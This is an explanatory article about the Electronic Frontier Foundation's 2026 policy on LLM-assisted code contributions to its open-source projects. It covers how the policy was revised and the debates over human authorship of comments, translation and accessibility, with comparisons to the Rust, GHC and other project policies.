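# The Electronic Frontier Foundation's policy on AI-written code and human-written documentation

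## EFF's software projects and how outsiders contribute to them

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is a US digital rights group that also publishes free software. In February 2026 it announced that its projects accept code written with large language models (LLMs), AI systems that generate text and code. EFF requires contributors to understand the code they submit, disclose their use of AI, and write comments and documentation themselves.

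Most of EFF's work is legal and political. Its staff sue over surveillance and free speech, testify before lawmakers and publish guides to online security. Individual donations make up about half of the group's support, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* page for users of one of its programs.

EFF says it also builds software to defend people where "users face threats to their privacy and security online". The tools support its campaigns too. For instance, EFF presents its tracker blocker as a way to promote advertising that does not follow people without their consent. Because a tracker blocker can see every page its user visits, EFF also wanted one from an organization that works for users and not for profit. EFF releases all of this software under free and open source licenses, which let anyone read the code, change it and share the result. Anyone can therefore offer changes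 back to EFF, and its rules on AI apply to those contributions.

### The five projects

EFF's volunteer page lists five active projects: Certbot, Boulder, Privacy Badger, Rayhunter and APKeep.

Certbot and Boulder work together to provide websites with the certificates used for encrypted connections. When a web address begins with "https", the browser encrypts the connection and checks the site's certificate, a small file in which a certificate authority confirms that whoever runs the server controls the domain name. Let's Encrypt is a certificate authority that issues certificates automatically and for free. EFF's *Free TLS Certificates from Let's Encrypt and Certbot* (2025) explains that website owners run Certbot on their own servers to fetch and install these certificates. Certbot sends a request to Boulder, Let's Encrypt's server software, which responds with a test of control over the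 domain, such as placing a particular file on the website. Once the site passes, Let's Encrypt issues the certificate and Certbot can switch the site to encrypted connections. In an older count, EFF found Certbot on more than 4 million servers, where it managed certificates for more than 31 million websites.

Boulder is the program on Let's Encrypt's side. Its maintainers, who run the project and decide which changes go in, say in Let's Encrypt's *Boulder* (2026) that they built it specifically for Let's Encrypt and warn other organizations that it is often a poor fit for them. The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt, reported 762 million websites served in its annual report (ISRG, 2025), up from 492 million a year earlier.

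EFF has less control over Boulder than over the other four projects. EFF helped launch Let's Encrypt, and one of its technologists helps maintain Boulder, but the code is in Let's Encrypt's own repository (the store of a project's files and their history) and has its own contributor guide. EFF's volunteer page still lists Boulder, directly below the AI rules. It is less clear whether those rules apply to people who contribute to Boulder than to people who contribute to Certbot.

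Privacy Badger is a browser extension that blocks trackers, the companies that record what a person reads across many websites. Most blockers use a list that people compile by hand, but Privacy Badger analyzes how outside companies' content behaves on the pages a user visits. If it detects the same company tracking on three separate sites, it stops loading that company's content. By default it also receives updates from an EFF project that scans thousands of popular sites for trackers. The extension has more than three million users, according to its developer's staff biography. Its listing in Mozilla's add-on store, EFF's *Privacy Badger*, showed 1,824,114 Firefox users in early July 2026. The extension needs permission to access data on every website its user opens, so a careless change to its code could do a good deal of harm.

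Rayhunter runs on a cheap mobile hotspot and looks for cell-site simulators, devices that pose as phone towers so that police or others can locate and identify nearby phones. The program reads the control messages between the hotspot and the tower and warns the user of suspicious ones, such as an attempt to push the connection down to 2G, an old and vulnerable standard (EFF, *Rayhunter*, 2026). EFF hopes the recordings will show whether anyone uses simulators against protests, and that people who fight such surveillance in court or in legislatures can use the data. EFF can't count Rayhunter's users because the program sends it no usage data. In September 2025 it estimated that people had installed Rayhunter on thousands of devices, while the information sheet of April 2026 gives the number of users as hundreds.

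APKeep has a narrower audience. It is a command-line program that downloads Android apps from Google Play and other sources, such as F-Droid, mostly so that researchers can analyze them. The group Exodus Privacy uses it to monitor how apps treat personal data. EFF also mentions a research team that used it to download 21,154 apps for a study of malware that evades detection.

Few people maintain these programs. EFF's online staff biographies in August 2026 listed a manager and three developers for Certbot. At least two of those developers also had other work, one on police surveillance and the other on explaining and defending encryption. One technologist listed Privacy Badger as her main task, and APKeep's lead developer also led a second EFF tool. The biographies may leave out people who help part-time, but they suggest teams of one to four people for software with millions of users.

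EFF asks on its volunteer page for designers, programmers, security auditors, testers and translators, citing its "limited amount of staff and time." Some projects rely heavily on volunteers. By September 2025, outsiders had contributed hundreds of improvements to Rayhunter, along with bug reports and corrections to its documentation. Researchers and users contributed most of the new features in APKeep 1.0.0, released in 2026.

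### From an idea to a release

In a hypothetical case, a volunteer who runs a small website might find that Certbot stops with an error whenever a certain settings file ends in a blank line. The fix might take only three lines of code, but it would also require a surprising amount of prose.

The volunteer first files an issue, a written report in the project's public tracker on GitHub, the website that hosts the code. A good issue describes what the person did, what happened and what should have happened. People unsure whether they have found a bug can ask first on the Let's Encrypt community forum, as Certbot's *CONTRIBUTING.md* advises. If the volunteer wanted Certbot to do something new, the issue would be a feature request. If the blank line let an attacker into the server, the volunteer would have found a security flaw, which EFF asks people to report privately. EFF also asks them to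 allow at least 90 days for a repair before they publish.

Certbot's *Developer Guide* recommends talking to the developers before writing any code, to make sure they have "the time and interest to review" the change. For example, the team is not accepting new plugins, the add-ons that adapt Certbot to other servers, while it rethinks its approach to them. Volunteers can still publish plugins separately.

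The volunteer then copies the repository, makes the fix and adds a test. The test is a short piece of code that gives Certbot a file ending in a blank line and checks that nothing breaks. Certbot's developers want thorough tests for every change. They also ask contributors to run automatic checks for errors and style on their own machines before submitting their code.

The volunteer may leave a comment in the code, a note for human readers that the computer ignores. The repair shows that the program now skips blank lines, but a comment can explain why: "Some hosting control panels add an empty line when they save this file." In Boulder's *CONTRIBUTING.md*, as it stood in 2025, the maintainers tell contributors not to comment on code that is already clear but to "make sure it's clear why things are being done".

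Certbot's style rules also provide for docstrings, which are more formal notes at the start of a function (a named block of code) that briefly describe what the function does, what it takes in and what it returns. A docstring sits in the code as a comment does, but documentation tools can extract it for a manual, so it is both a comment and documentation.

Documentation is text that explains the software to its users or developers, such as manuals and guides. Certbot keeps its documentation in the same repository as the code, and its developers want documentation updates submitted together with the code changes that require them. The blank line may not require an update, but if the volunteer had added a new setting, the manual would have to explain it.

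The volunteer saves the finished work as a commit, a recorded step in the project's history, with a commit description of what the change does and why. The volunteer then opens a pull request, which proposes the change to the maintainers and has its own description. Boulder's maintainers want that description to include the contributor's goal. GitHub runs the project's tests automatically, and the contributor has to fix any failures.

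A maintainer then reviews the change by reading it, perhaps trying it out, and asking questions. The maintainer might ask why the change skips the blank line here and not where Certbot first opens the file. The volunteer might reply that another part of the program counts the lines in the same file, so removing one early would make the count wrong. Or the volunteer might agree and move the fix. Several rounds of this are normal, and the replies are another kind of text that somebody has to write.

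Boulder's written rules give an idea of how much work it takes to review outside contributions. At least one designated code owner other than the author must approve every pull request. Two trusted contributors should also approve it, and the maintainers say that nobody should waive this second rule for a change from an outsider. Any new commit cancels earlier approvals, so a reviewer has to look again after each correction. Reviewers should also read the tests as rigorously as the code and check that they test what they claim to. A three-line fix from a stranger can therefore occupy two people more than once. The size of that burden and EFF's efforts to limit it matter a great deal to its policy on AI.

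If the reviewers are satisfied, one of them merges the change into the main version of the code. Certbot and Boulder both use a "squash merge", which combines all the volunteer's commits into one. The change then goes out in a later release. Boulder's maintainers mark a new release every week, and Certbot's users get new releases through several packaging systems.

Code comments and documentation travel with the source code. The description of the merged commit stays in the repository's history, where a developer puzzled by the line about blank lines can look it up five years later. The issue, the pull request's description and the replies to reviewers stay on GitHub. They are mostly useful in the days before the merge, when a maintainer is deciding whether to trust the change.

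### Where LLMs and coding agents come in

An LLM can help at any of these steps. In the simplest case, the volunteer pastes Certbot's error message into a chatbot and copies the suggested repair into the file, but still runs the tests, opens the pull request and responds to the reviewer. A coding agent, which is an LLM-based program that edits files, runs code and can submit changes with little human input, can do more of the work. Given the text of the issue and perhaps only a sentence of instruction from the volunteer, an agent can search the repository for the faulty function, change it, run the tests, and use any failures to revise the change until the tests pass. It can then write the code comment, the commit description and the pull request, and draft an answer when the maintainer asks about the line count.

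Agents can also act in public project spaces without a person checking each step. The *AI/LLM tool policy* of PROJ, a software library for converting map coordinates, bans agents that act in the project's public spaces without human approval, and gives the @claude agent on GitHub as an example. The ban also covers automated review tools that publish comments no person has read.

EFF judged LLM use in 2026 so pervasive that a complete ban would be impractical to enforce. It gave no figure, and a reliable one would be hard to produce for projects like these. LLMs are good at writing code that looks mostly human, as EFF observed in February, so a maintainer often learns that a contributor used one only if the contributor mentions it.

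## What the policy says and how it changed in 2026

EFF decided to set conditions on AI-written code instead of banning it, and has published two versions of those conditions. Samantha Baldwin and Alexis Hancock of EFF announced the first, a four-line rule, in a blog post in February 2026. A much longer text replaced it in the spring and was still on EFF's volunteer page on 23 November. Baldwin and Hancock described the rule in slightly different words from the rule itself, so their post needs to be compared with both versions.

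An aggregator's summary of the post *EFF's Policy on LLM-Assisted Contributions to Our Open-Source Projects* is time-stamped 00:42 UTC on 20 February, which was still the afternoon of 19 February in California. The four-line rule is slightly older than the post, since Baldwin and Hancock write that EFF "recently introduced" it, but they don't give the exact date.

### The four lines and the announcement

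In the February rule, EFF asked contributors to disclose their use of LLMs and to "please refrain from submissions that you haven't thoroughly understood, reviewed, and tested". The Register, a technology news site, quoted the latter request in its report on the policy (excerpts appear in Briefly's *EFF policy says bots can code but humans must write the docs*). EFF also told contributors that "Descriptions and comments should be made by you" and allowed project leads to decide that a submission was not reasonably reviewable.

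Most of this is phrased as a request. Only the fourth line gives EFF a power. That power is broad because the line sets no size limit and no test of what counts as reasonable, which leaves the decision to whoever leads the project.

The announcement instead emphasizes that EFF "explicitly" requires contributors to understand their code and humans to write the comments and documentation. It mentions disclosure three paragraphs later, as a way to help maintainers spend their time well. Baldwin and Hancock complain about code that nobody can review, but they don't mention that project leads may reject it.

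| Subject | Announcement (February) | Four-line rule (February) | Current policy (by 1 June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text a person must write | Comments and documentation | Descriptions and comments | Commit descriptions and comments |
| Understanding | Contributors must understand their code | Contributors should understand, review and test their submissions | The same, now as a "must"; contributors also handle later changes themselves |
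| Disclosure | A help to maintainers | Contributors disclose LLM use | Contributors must disclose AI-generated and AI-assisted work |
| Reviewability | A worry, with no rule attached | Project leads decide | Lower priority on four grounds, including size above about 400 lines |
| Replies to reviewers | Nothing | Nothing | No output from AI coding tools |
| Issues and feature requests | Nothing | Nothing | Contributors write issues themselves and base feature requests on their own understanding |
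| Security reports | Nothing | Nothing | A person must check fully auto-generated reports |

### The missing word "documentation"

As the first row of the table shows, Baldwin and Hancock told the public that a human must write the documentation, but neither version of the rule uses that wording.

Suppose a volunteer uses an LLM to add a new setting to Certbot, which also requires a change to the manual. The LLM may write the code but not the code comments, and EFF's texts differ on whether it may write the manual page. The announcement clearly prohibits an LLM-written page. The four-line rule might also prohibit it, since a manual describes software and "descriptions" could cover that. EFF ruled out this reading when it changed the phrase to "commit descriptions". Read literally, the current policy allows an LLM to draft the page, provided that the volunteer discloses this and has understood,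 reviewed and tested the result.

Docstrings count as comments, so a person has to write them, but a volunteer could use an LLM to write the same sentences in the manual.

"Descriptions" alone would also naturally include the description of a pull request, which a maintainer reads first, but the extra word "commit" limits the term to descriptions of commits. EFF does, however, object in the policy's introduction to people who use AI to submit pull requests.

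EFF probably didn't mean to relax anything here, because nearly every other change in the revision is stricter. More likely, the people who drafted the rule were thinking of the text that surrounds a code change, and Baldwin and Hancock used a more familiar phrase, but this is a guess. Certbot's developer guide doesn't settle the question because it has no passage on AI. For a volunteer, writing the manual page by hand is the safer choice.

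### EFF's reasons in February

Baldwin and Hancock devote most of the announcement to the burden of reviewing code. They write that EFF wants good software, not just more lines of code in less time. LLM-written code can look like a person's work while hiding bugs, and those bugs can recur at scale. This makes it exhausting to review, especially for small teams. Even well-intentioned people can easily submit faulty code, and if they don't understand it, the maintainer may have to restructure it instead of just reviewing it. Baldwin and Hancock also worry that AI could bring in a great many changes that are barely useful or that nobody can review.

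These are reasons to want careful contributors, but they don't directly explain why a person has to write the comments and documentation, the most distinctive part of the policy. Baldwin and Hancock come closest to an explanation when they list "hallucination, omission, exaggeration, or misrepresentation" as faults in code. It is hard to see how a line of code could exaggerate, but a description of it could, for instance with a claim that a fix handles every malformed settings file when it handles only blank lines. They may want people to write the text because maintainers rely on it to learn what a change does, but they never quite make that argument.

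The EFF does not ban LLMs because a ban would be hard to enforce and because banning a tool is "against our general ethos". The second reason, a matter of principle, would still apply if AI-written code could be reliably detected.

The announcement ends with broader concerns about privacy, censorship, ethics and climate, which Baldwin and Hancock attribute to "many" people and see largely as a continuation of technology companies' older habits. They say the companies behind LLMs have put profits ahead of people and are again asking the public to trust them. They also repeat EFF's position that extending copyright is an impractical answer to AI-generated content.

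EFF did not make any of these complaints a condition for contributing. It does not ask which model a contributor used, which company made it or how much energy it consumed, so a volunteer who uses the largest commercial coding agent has the same obligations as one who runs a small open model on a laptop. The complaints explain EFF's reluctant tone better than they explain its rules. It would have been hard for EFF to act on all of them without adopting something close to the ban it had rejected.

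### The longer policy

Archived copies show that EFF replaced the four lines with the longer text between mid-April and 1 June 2026, so the short rule lasted between eight and fifteen weeks after the announcement.

The new text opens with a different purpose. EFF describes its developers as "a team of humans" who are glad to help other humans gain experience so that they can contribute better to its projects. EFF argues that people don't build that experience when they use AI to write the code, submit the pull request and talk to the reviewers. It remains open to AI-generated code but will prioritize human-written code in order to build a community.

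EFF also says that if it only wanted generated code, it could generate the code itself and "skip the extra step" of reviewing what a stranger had generated.

An experienced maintainer might spend two hours guiding a newcomer through a repair that the maintainer could have made in twenty minutes. The extra time is worthwhile if the newcomer comes back the following month needing only half an hour of help, and perhaps reviews other people's changes a year later. EFF worries that a newcomer who passes the maintainer's questions to an LLM will need the same two hours every time.

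Progress in AI also affects the two purposes differently. Much of the February case rests on hidden bugs, so it weakens as LLMs write better code. The later case doesn't, because in EFF's view even a flawless pull request from a coding agent teaches its sender little, and EFF could have run the agent itself. But EFF offers no evidence that volunteers who use AI learn less. Its argument that it could run the agent itself is also incomplete, because an outsider can contribute more than a prompt. The volunteer with the blank line in a settings file knows that the bug exists and has a server on which it appears, where they can test the repair. EFF's developers may not know about the bug or have such a server. The current policy still allows that kind of help, since anyone can report the bug as long as they write the report themselves.

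### Lower priority, and four ways to sink further

In practice, AI-written code now starts with a lower priority than human-written code. EFF then lists four grounds on which it will "deprioritize" a submission:

- The change isn't in the team's projected work plan.
- The contributor sends several pull requests within a short time.
- The contributor has not read, or has ignored, the checklists for contributions and pull requests.
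- The pull request is too large for one person to review in a reasonable time, which EFF puts at about 400 lines of code.

The list comes after a sentence about AI-assisted contributions, so it presumably applies only to those, although its heading refers simply to "your submissions".

The first ground may matter most to an ordinary volunteer, because a bug that nobody has reported can't be in anyone's work plan. If the volunteer fixes the blank-line error with an LLM, the pull request may go toward the back of the queue even though the fix is three lines long, carefully tested and disclosed as LLM-written. The same fix written by hand would not be moved back. The volunteer can make a delay less likely by first filing an issue and waiting for the developers to take an interest, which Certbot's team already recommends for any change.

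EFF doesn't say that it will close a deprioritized pull request, but it doesn't promise to review it eventually either. With teams this small, deprioritizing a pull request may have much the same effect as rejecting it. EFF removed the February line about project leads, and the 400-line figure partly replaces it. Contributors can check their changes against that figure before they submit. EFF gives no number for "multiple" pull requests or a "short cycle", and it doesn't say whether tests count toward the 400 lines.

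### New rules for conversations, issues and security reports

The seven guidelines that follow are firmer than the February rule, with "must" replacing most uses of "please" and "should". EFF also asks contributors to disclose whether their work was AI-generated or AI-assisted, but doesn't define the difference.

The largest addition in 2026 sets rules for contributors after they open a pull request. They may not answer maintainers' questions with the output of an AI coding tool. EFF presents this as a matter of courtesy, since the maintainer took the time to write to them personally and should get a personal reply. Contributors must also understand and handle any further changes themselves, and not send "a generated answer for our feedback".

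Oddly, that last condition is worded more strictly than any rule for the first draft, which an LLM may write. If a maintainer then asks for the blank-line check to move to another function, the volunteer apparently can't just forward the request to the LLM and submit the result. EFF may only mean that the volunteer has to stay in charge of the revision, since "handled by you" does not necessarily mean "typed by you".

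*Reducing Vibe Coded Slop PRs*, an undated Rayhunter discussion about poor AI-written pull requests, suggests why a project might set that limit. One participant proposed adding a file of instructions for coding agents to prevent giant pull requests for features that nobody had discussed. An agent would read the file at the start of a session, direct its user to the contributor guide and ask questions such as whether anyone had requested the feature.

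Another view in the thread was that contributors were responsible for reading the guide, and that the project should not configure their tools for them. On this view, if Claude, Anthropic's AI model, produced nonsense, the project would close the pull request and blame the user. Further down, a commenter had "no problem" with a sloppy first version if the contributor recognized the faults after review and could fix them without much pushing. The commenter thought code that didn't work at all was easy to spot and reject, but submissions that didn't improve after review were a burden.

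EFF's current policy closely matches this experience. It allows a generated first draft, requires a human during review and gives lower priority to large or unplanned changes. The thread can't prove where the policy's wording came from, especially without a date, but it shows that people on one of EFF's own projects were dealing with these problems.

EFF extended its rules to people who submit no code. They must fill out issues themselves rather than auto-generate them. Anyone requesting a feature must base the request on their own understanding and be able to explain it. This would be easy for the volunteer with the blank line, who saw the error happen, but harder for somebody who had asked an LLM for possible improvements to Certbot and pasted in the answer.

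The rule for security reports is looser. EFF allows fully auto-generated reports if a person reviews, tests and confirms them before sending them, and if they follow the project's own vulnerability policy. An LLM could therefore draft a report of a serious security flaw in Certbot, but not a report of an ordinary bug. EFF doesn't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that a real security flaw is dangerous however the report is written, so maintainers care most about whether a person has confirmed that the flaw exists.

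### No public explanation for the revision

EFF does not seem to have announced the longer policy or explained why it replaced the shorter one. In late May, EFF's *Related Content* page for the "open-source" tag listed only the February post, but this is weak evidence on its own, since EFF may have changed the policy only days before or after. The best clue to the reason for the change is in the policy, where EFF writes that it is "forced to be much more stringent" about its interactions with contributors who use AI. This wording suggests that EFF was responding to experience, as do the grounds for lower priority, which look like a list of things people had done.

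The revision doesn't appear to reflect a broader turn against AI at EFF. In a membership appeal from 7 July, *Help EFF Cut the AI Hype*, Jue (2026) criticizes companies for forcing AI tools on the public but says EFF's goal is to make sure that AI "can serve your privacy and free expression". EFF took much the same position in February, when it disliked the industry but declined to ban its tools.

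### Press and public reaction

The February announcement received a little coverage, most of it descriptive. Ground News, a news aggregator, counted three articles on its page *EFF policy says bots can code but humans must write the docs*, which takes its title from The Register's headline. The Register's subheading repeated the complaint about "just trust us", calling the phrase Big Tech's "hackneyed catchphrase".

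Amanda Brock, chief executive of OpenUK, a British organization that promotes open technology, told The Register that the open source community was only now starting to understand what AI-generated code was doing to projects and their maintainers. According to Briefly's summary, OpenUK warned that low-quality AI contributions could overwhelm maintainers. Brock's statement supports EFF's account of the problem but doesn't address whether human-written comments would help solve it.

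*The open source world can write its own rules for AI*, a blog post, was more openly favorable. It discussed EFF's policy alongside one that MicroPython, a version of the Python programming language for very small computers, had published within the same 24 hours. MicroPython had added a question about AI to every pull request and required a person to review any AI-written code. The blogger noted that both projects had chosen transparency over a ban, apparently independently, and credited EFF with explaining its reasons more fully. In the blogger's view, projects can't stop people from using these tools but can make them take responsibility for the results.

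Reasoned criticism of EFF's policy is harder to find. The coverage responds to the February announcement, so it leaves out the parts of the current policy that seem most open to dispute, such as the lower priority for AI-written code and the ban on AI-written replies. The Register's headline also helped establish the idea that at EFF "humans must write the docs", but the volunteer page doesn't include this requirement.

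## Which writing has to come from a person

Under EFF's current policy, commit descriptions and comments "must be written by you", but EFF doesn't define "written". The rule is easy to apply when a volunteer types a comment unaided, or when a coding agent inserts one that nobody reads. It is harder to apply to the many contributors who now work somewhere in between.

The blank-line repair, for example, came with the comment "Some hosting control panels add an empty line when they save this file." That sentence could reach the code in three ways:

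- The volunteer composes it and types every word.
- The volunteer writes "some panel put empty line when saving" and an LLM polishes the English.
- An LLM drafts it, and the volunteer checks that it is true and approves it.

EFF clearly accepts a comment that the volunteer composed and almost certainly rejects one that the volunteer only approved. A separate rule already requires contributors to understand, review and test everything they submit, so if approval counted as writing, the rule on comments would add nothing. The policy doesn't address polishing, grammar correction, translation, dictation or disability. The disclosure rule applies to the whole contribution and doesn't settle how much help a comment may have had.

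In its February announcement, EFF asked for comments and documentation "authored by a human", which may be looser. The developers of GHC, the main Haskell compiler, argued about authorship in July 2026. Simon Peyton Jones (2026), who drafted an AI policy for the project, proposed to count contributors as human authors if they carefully reviewed and understood every line, revised it where necessary and took full responsibility for it. Wolfgang Jeltsch objected that an author is someone who creates a work, so such a person would only be a reviewer. Peyton Jones kept the term but added "for the purposes of this policy". He thought it would be odd to have to retype a one-line change suggested by Claude if he would have written it identically himself. Another developer suggested that "ownership" better described what Peyton Jones wanted, which was for a person to vouch for each line.

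By 26 July Peyton Jones was adding a note that authorship did not mean "typed every word", and he recommended, but did not require, that people write the text themselves. Jeltsch (2026) replied that each revision had weakened the policy further and that it no longer worked as a compromise.

Peyton Jones has a point about retyping. A volunteer can copy out an LLM's comment by hand without choosing any of the words, so typing is a poor test. Moritz Angermann (2026), another GHC developer, tried to clarify the vocabulary with seven terms. He reserved "human-written" for text in which a person composed every substantive character. "Human-authored" text could include passages from a machine, as long as a person understood, revised and took responsibility for the result. A contributor who signed as Tom replied that every term except "human-written" seemed to cover text with large LLM-written sections.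 Tom would allow "human-written" text to include a three-word phrase copied from a chatbot, but not much more.

EFF's "written by you" is closest to Tom's version. A workable definition is that text is human-written if the volunteer decided what to say and composed the sentences. Small corrections probably don't change that, but starting from an LLM's draft does. PROJ is more permissive about documentation, since it expressly allows pages that an LLM generates and a contributor then checks and edits.

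According to Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, five teams working on the Rust programming language recently adopted rules for its main repository that include the stricter test. Under the Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy*, LLM-generated text still counts as LLM-created no matter how much a person edits it, because the first draft sets a style that is very hard to change. The policy exempts trivial changes, such as fixing a typo or replacing a word with a synonym.

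### Two meanings of "comments"

Programmers use "comment" both for a note inside the code and for a remark in a discussion on GitHub. Several AI policies use the second meaning. The *AI POLICY* of rust-analyzer, a programming tool, tells contributors not to generate comments with AI "when communicating with maintainers". In *doc*, willcl-ark (2026) proposed almost the same sentence, adapted from two other projects, for Bitcoin Core, the main software for running Bitcoin. Neither sentence covers notes in the code.

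A volunteer who knows those policies could read EFF's rule the same way and conclude that an LLM may write every comment and docstring in a Certbot patch. But by "comments" EFF probably means notes in the code, because it mentions them together with commit descriptions, has a separate rule about replies to maintainers, and paired comments with documentation in February.

This interpretation leaves a small gap. The rule about replies covers answers to EFF's "questions or requests", so it doesn't obviously apply to a volunteer who posts an unprompted, LLM-written opinion on somebody else's pull request. Reading "comments" to include discussion remarks would close the gap. The four-line February rule had no line about replies, so its "comments" could have meant code comments, discussion remarks, or both. The Rust Project avoids this ambiguity by listing the two separately. It bans LLM-created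 remarks from personal accounts, including issues and pull request descriptions, and it bans LLM-created documentation, which it defines to include non-trivial comments in the source. Until EFF makes a similar distinction, it is safer for volunteers to write both kinds themselves.

### Dictation, drafts and other hard cases

A volunteer who dictates a comment has chosen its words, so dictation should satisfy EFF. It is less clear whether EFF would accept a transcript that an LLM has cleaned up. In the discussion thread *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, a contributor with repetitive strain injury in both wrists asked whether the Rust rules banned speech-to-text software that corrects misheard words with an LLM. One participant replied that this should be fine without disclosure. Another distinguished transcribing words from interpreting intent. Choosing whether to spell a spoken "foo bar" as "foo_bar"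 or "FooBar" is still transcription, but replacing the variable the speaker named with one the speaker probably meant is interpretation.

The same contributor used AI autocompletion to save keystrokes. Rust's teams treat autocompleted code like a chatbot's output, so even a trivial completion technically needs disclosure. The first person to reply called this requirement "probably overboard". Linebender, a group of open source graphics projects, excuses single-line completions and small blocks of boilerplate but treats a completed function much like an agent's work. A similar rule for EFF's comments would let software finish a phrase the volunteer had begun but not supply the reason for skipping blank lines.

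Those tools help people who have trouble typing, but they do less for someone whose disability makes it hard to compose sentences. That person may need an LLM to turn rough notes into a readable comment. Read strictly, EFF's rule lets an LLM write their code but not a one-line comment above it. They could ask for an exception, but might then have to explain their disability to strangers, possibly in a public issue tracker.

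Grammar correction seems the least troubling kind of AI help. Linebender lets contributors use AI to check their grammar or find ways to reword a sentence without disclosing it. A strict disclosure rule can become slightly absurd for such small changes. During the GHC debate, Angermann announced that assistive technology had changed one word of his email.

An AI draft that the volunteer rewrites line by line is harder to judge. Rust's teams would still call an edited draft LLM-created, but they let contributors ask an LLM for possible solutions, learn from them and then write from scratch. In practice, the difference may be whether the contributor still has the LLM's sentences on the screen. EFF would probably accept a comment that kept none of the draft's sentences, and a volunteer can avoid the doubt by closing the draft before writing. Linebender requires contributors to disclose LLM use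 even when their documentation only follows an LLM's outline.

Coding agents also tend to insert comments that nobody asked for. EFF's rule covers "all" comments, so the volunteer has to remove them and write new ones where the code needs an explanation. The volunteer also has to replace any commit description the agent supplied. Rust's rule covers only non-trivial comments, such as docstrings, safety notes and multi-paragraph explanations. Deleting an agent's comments may improve the code anyway, since many only restate what the next line does.

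Reference pages that ordinary software extracts from code are an easier case. If a person wrote the docstrings, a person wrote the sentences on the page. EFF's rule also applies only to AI-assisted contributions, and this software doesn't use AI. But an LLM that writes a page about an undocumented function composes the explanation itself. Wolfgang Jeltsch (2026) defended treating LLMs differently from editors and macros, arguing that users can understand how the older tools work. Angermann disagreed but didn't want to argue over what "understanding" means.

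The rule has a gap when it comes to tests. Programmers often name a test after the behavior it checks, and "test_skips_blank_line_added_by_hosting_panel" gives a maintainer nearly as much information as the comment does. But the name is code, so EFF lets an LLM write it. The name can also be wrong in the same way as a comment, as when "test_handles_all_malformed_files" only tries a blank line. Some projects have looser rules for tests than for other code. GCC, the GNU project's collection of compilers, declines substantial LLM-generated contributions but lets its maintainers accept LLM-generated test cases, according to *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (2026).

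Error messages raise the same problem. Rust's teams don't let an LLM write the text of the compiler's warnings and errors, though it may help with the code that triggers them. EFF has no such rule, so an LLM could write the message that Certbot's users see when a settings file is broken. Extending EFF's documentation rule to every name and message would be awkward, because volunteers would then have to rename much of the code that EFF allows an LLM to write. It seems better to let reviewers catch misleading names.

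### Contributors who write English with difficulty

A rule that a person must write the text burdens some people more than others. A native English speaker might write the blank-line comment in a minute, while a volunteer from Brazil who programs equally well might spend half an hour and still worry about how it sounds. EFF has reason to expect such volunteers, because it lists "translating interfaces" among the jobs it wants volunteers to do.

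Almost as soon as Peyton Jones (2026) sent GHC's developers his draft on 10 July, Angermann objected that it ignored people who speak English as a second language. He would be very happy for them to use an LLM to make their documentation clearer and more idiomatic, provided that they took responsibility for the result. Jeltsch warned that people might then delegate the work instead of training themselves to write better. Angermann called this gatekeeping and compared it to telling people not to use calculators. Jeltsch felt misrepresented and declined to answer in detail. Angermann replied that perhaps he should have used a tool to write a more coherent response, since English was a challenge for him.

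Jeltsch's argument is reasonable for someone who wants to improve their English, but a volunteer may only want to fix Certbot. The argument also depends on the idea that people do their thinking while composing in English. An earlier GHC draft had recommended writing documentation by hand because it forces the writer to consider each word. Angermann answered that he uses three or four languages on a normal day, doesn't think in English and may not think in words at all. If so, a person can fully work out an explanation before putting it into English, and an LLM that translates it does none of the reasoning.

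Tom replied with the stronger point that many people have to read documentation, including people who strongly dislike AI prose, and they don't benefit from the time the writer saved. Tom also complained about having to read the same points repeatedly in the debate itself, padded out by an LLM. But padding is mostly a problem with generated text, since a faithful translation of two sentences should still be about two sentences long.

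Angermann's case went beyond language. He told the list that his team contributed to GHC as part of its work, and that an official preference against LLM-assisted contributions would make it harder to justify the time and money. Angermann (2026) also read the draft as asking people who use "assistive technology" to stay away, but he used that term for AI coding tools in general. His emails therefore give little evidence of how many people would be unable to contribute without language help, and no one in the exchange offered a number.

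Some projects think that tolerating imperfect English is enough. The *LLM usage policy* of Hare, a programming language, bans AI even for translation, but it promises that the community will read mistakes generously and lets people write in their own language. The Bitcoin Core proposal originally let non-native speakers edit their remarks with AI. One reviewer suggested removing the clause because nobody minded a grammar mistake and contributors with no English were rare, and willcl-ark agreed. Tolerance helps only if contributors believe their mistakes will be accepted. Linebender reports that most of its contributors don't speak English as their first language and acknowledges that some feel anxious about it. EFF hasn't promised to be tolerant, although its small teams may well be.

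A volunteer who avoids AI entirely may still be suspected of using it. The Rust Project warns its reviewers that writing style is not evidence of AI use, and that second-language speakers and neurodivergent people are among those most likely to be accused of writing like an LLM.

Several projects treat translating a person's words differently from generating text for them. The developers of LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, strongly recommend that contributors write their own pull request descriptions, but accept tools for translation and copy-editing. Linebender usually doesn't require people to disclose translations, except in pull request descriptions. Rust's teams require disclosure and prefer that people post the original alongside the translation. They point out that machine translation can introduce misunderstandings, which readers who know the original language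 can't correct without the original text.

When developers discussed a temporary ban on LLM contributions to GCC, Myers (2026) asked in *Nominations for Anthropic's Claude for Open Source program* what the ban would mean for non-native speakers who translate their comments. EFF's policy raises the same question. Its rule on replies bars "the output of your AI coding tools", which wouldn't normally include a translation program, but many volunteers would use one chatbot for both coding and translation. Rust's practice would suit EFF fairly well. The Brazilian volunteer could write the explanation in Portuguese, put the English version in the code, and post both in the pull request with a note that AI had translated it.

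Julian Ospald and Moritz Angermann were on opposite sides of the GHC debate, but on 28 July, after two days of video calls, they found some common ground in *A shared statement on our environment in the face of LLMs*. They wanted contributors to label LLM-generated content and not to feed someone's email into an LLM for an answer. They also wanted a community so supportive and accessible that nobody would feel the need to use an LLM. Jeltsch wrote that the statement largely matched his views. The statement doesn't mention translation, so it leaves Angermann's original complaint unresolved.

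## Reasons for requiring human explanations of machine-written code

EFF lets an LLM write a function but not the comment above it. At first this seems backwards, because a mistake in the function can stop a website from renewing its certificate, while a mistake in the comment changes nothing that the computer does. EFF has never argued for the rule in full. Its two policy texts and the rules of similar projects suggest an argument in four steps:

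1. A good comment records why the programmer made a choice, which the code doesn't show. This step is a reconstruction, although Boulder's maintainers do ask for comments of that kind.
2. An LLM asked for an explanation afterwards restates the code or invents a reason. EFF comes close to this one, since it warned in February about hallucination and misrepresentation, but it was describing contributions in general.
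3. Tests can expose wrong code, but nothing runs a wrong comment. This is also a reconstruction.
4. Writing the explanation shows that the contributor understands the change. EFF requires contributors to understand their code, but it doesn't present writing as the proof.

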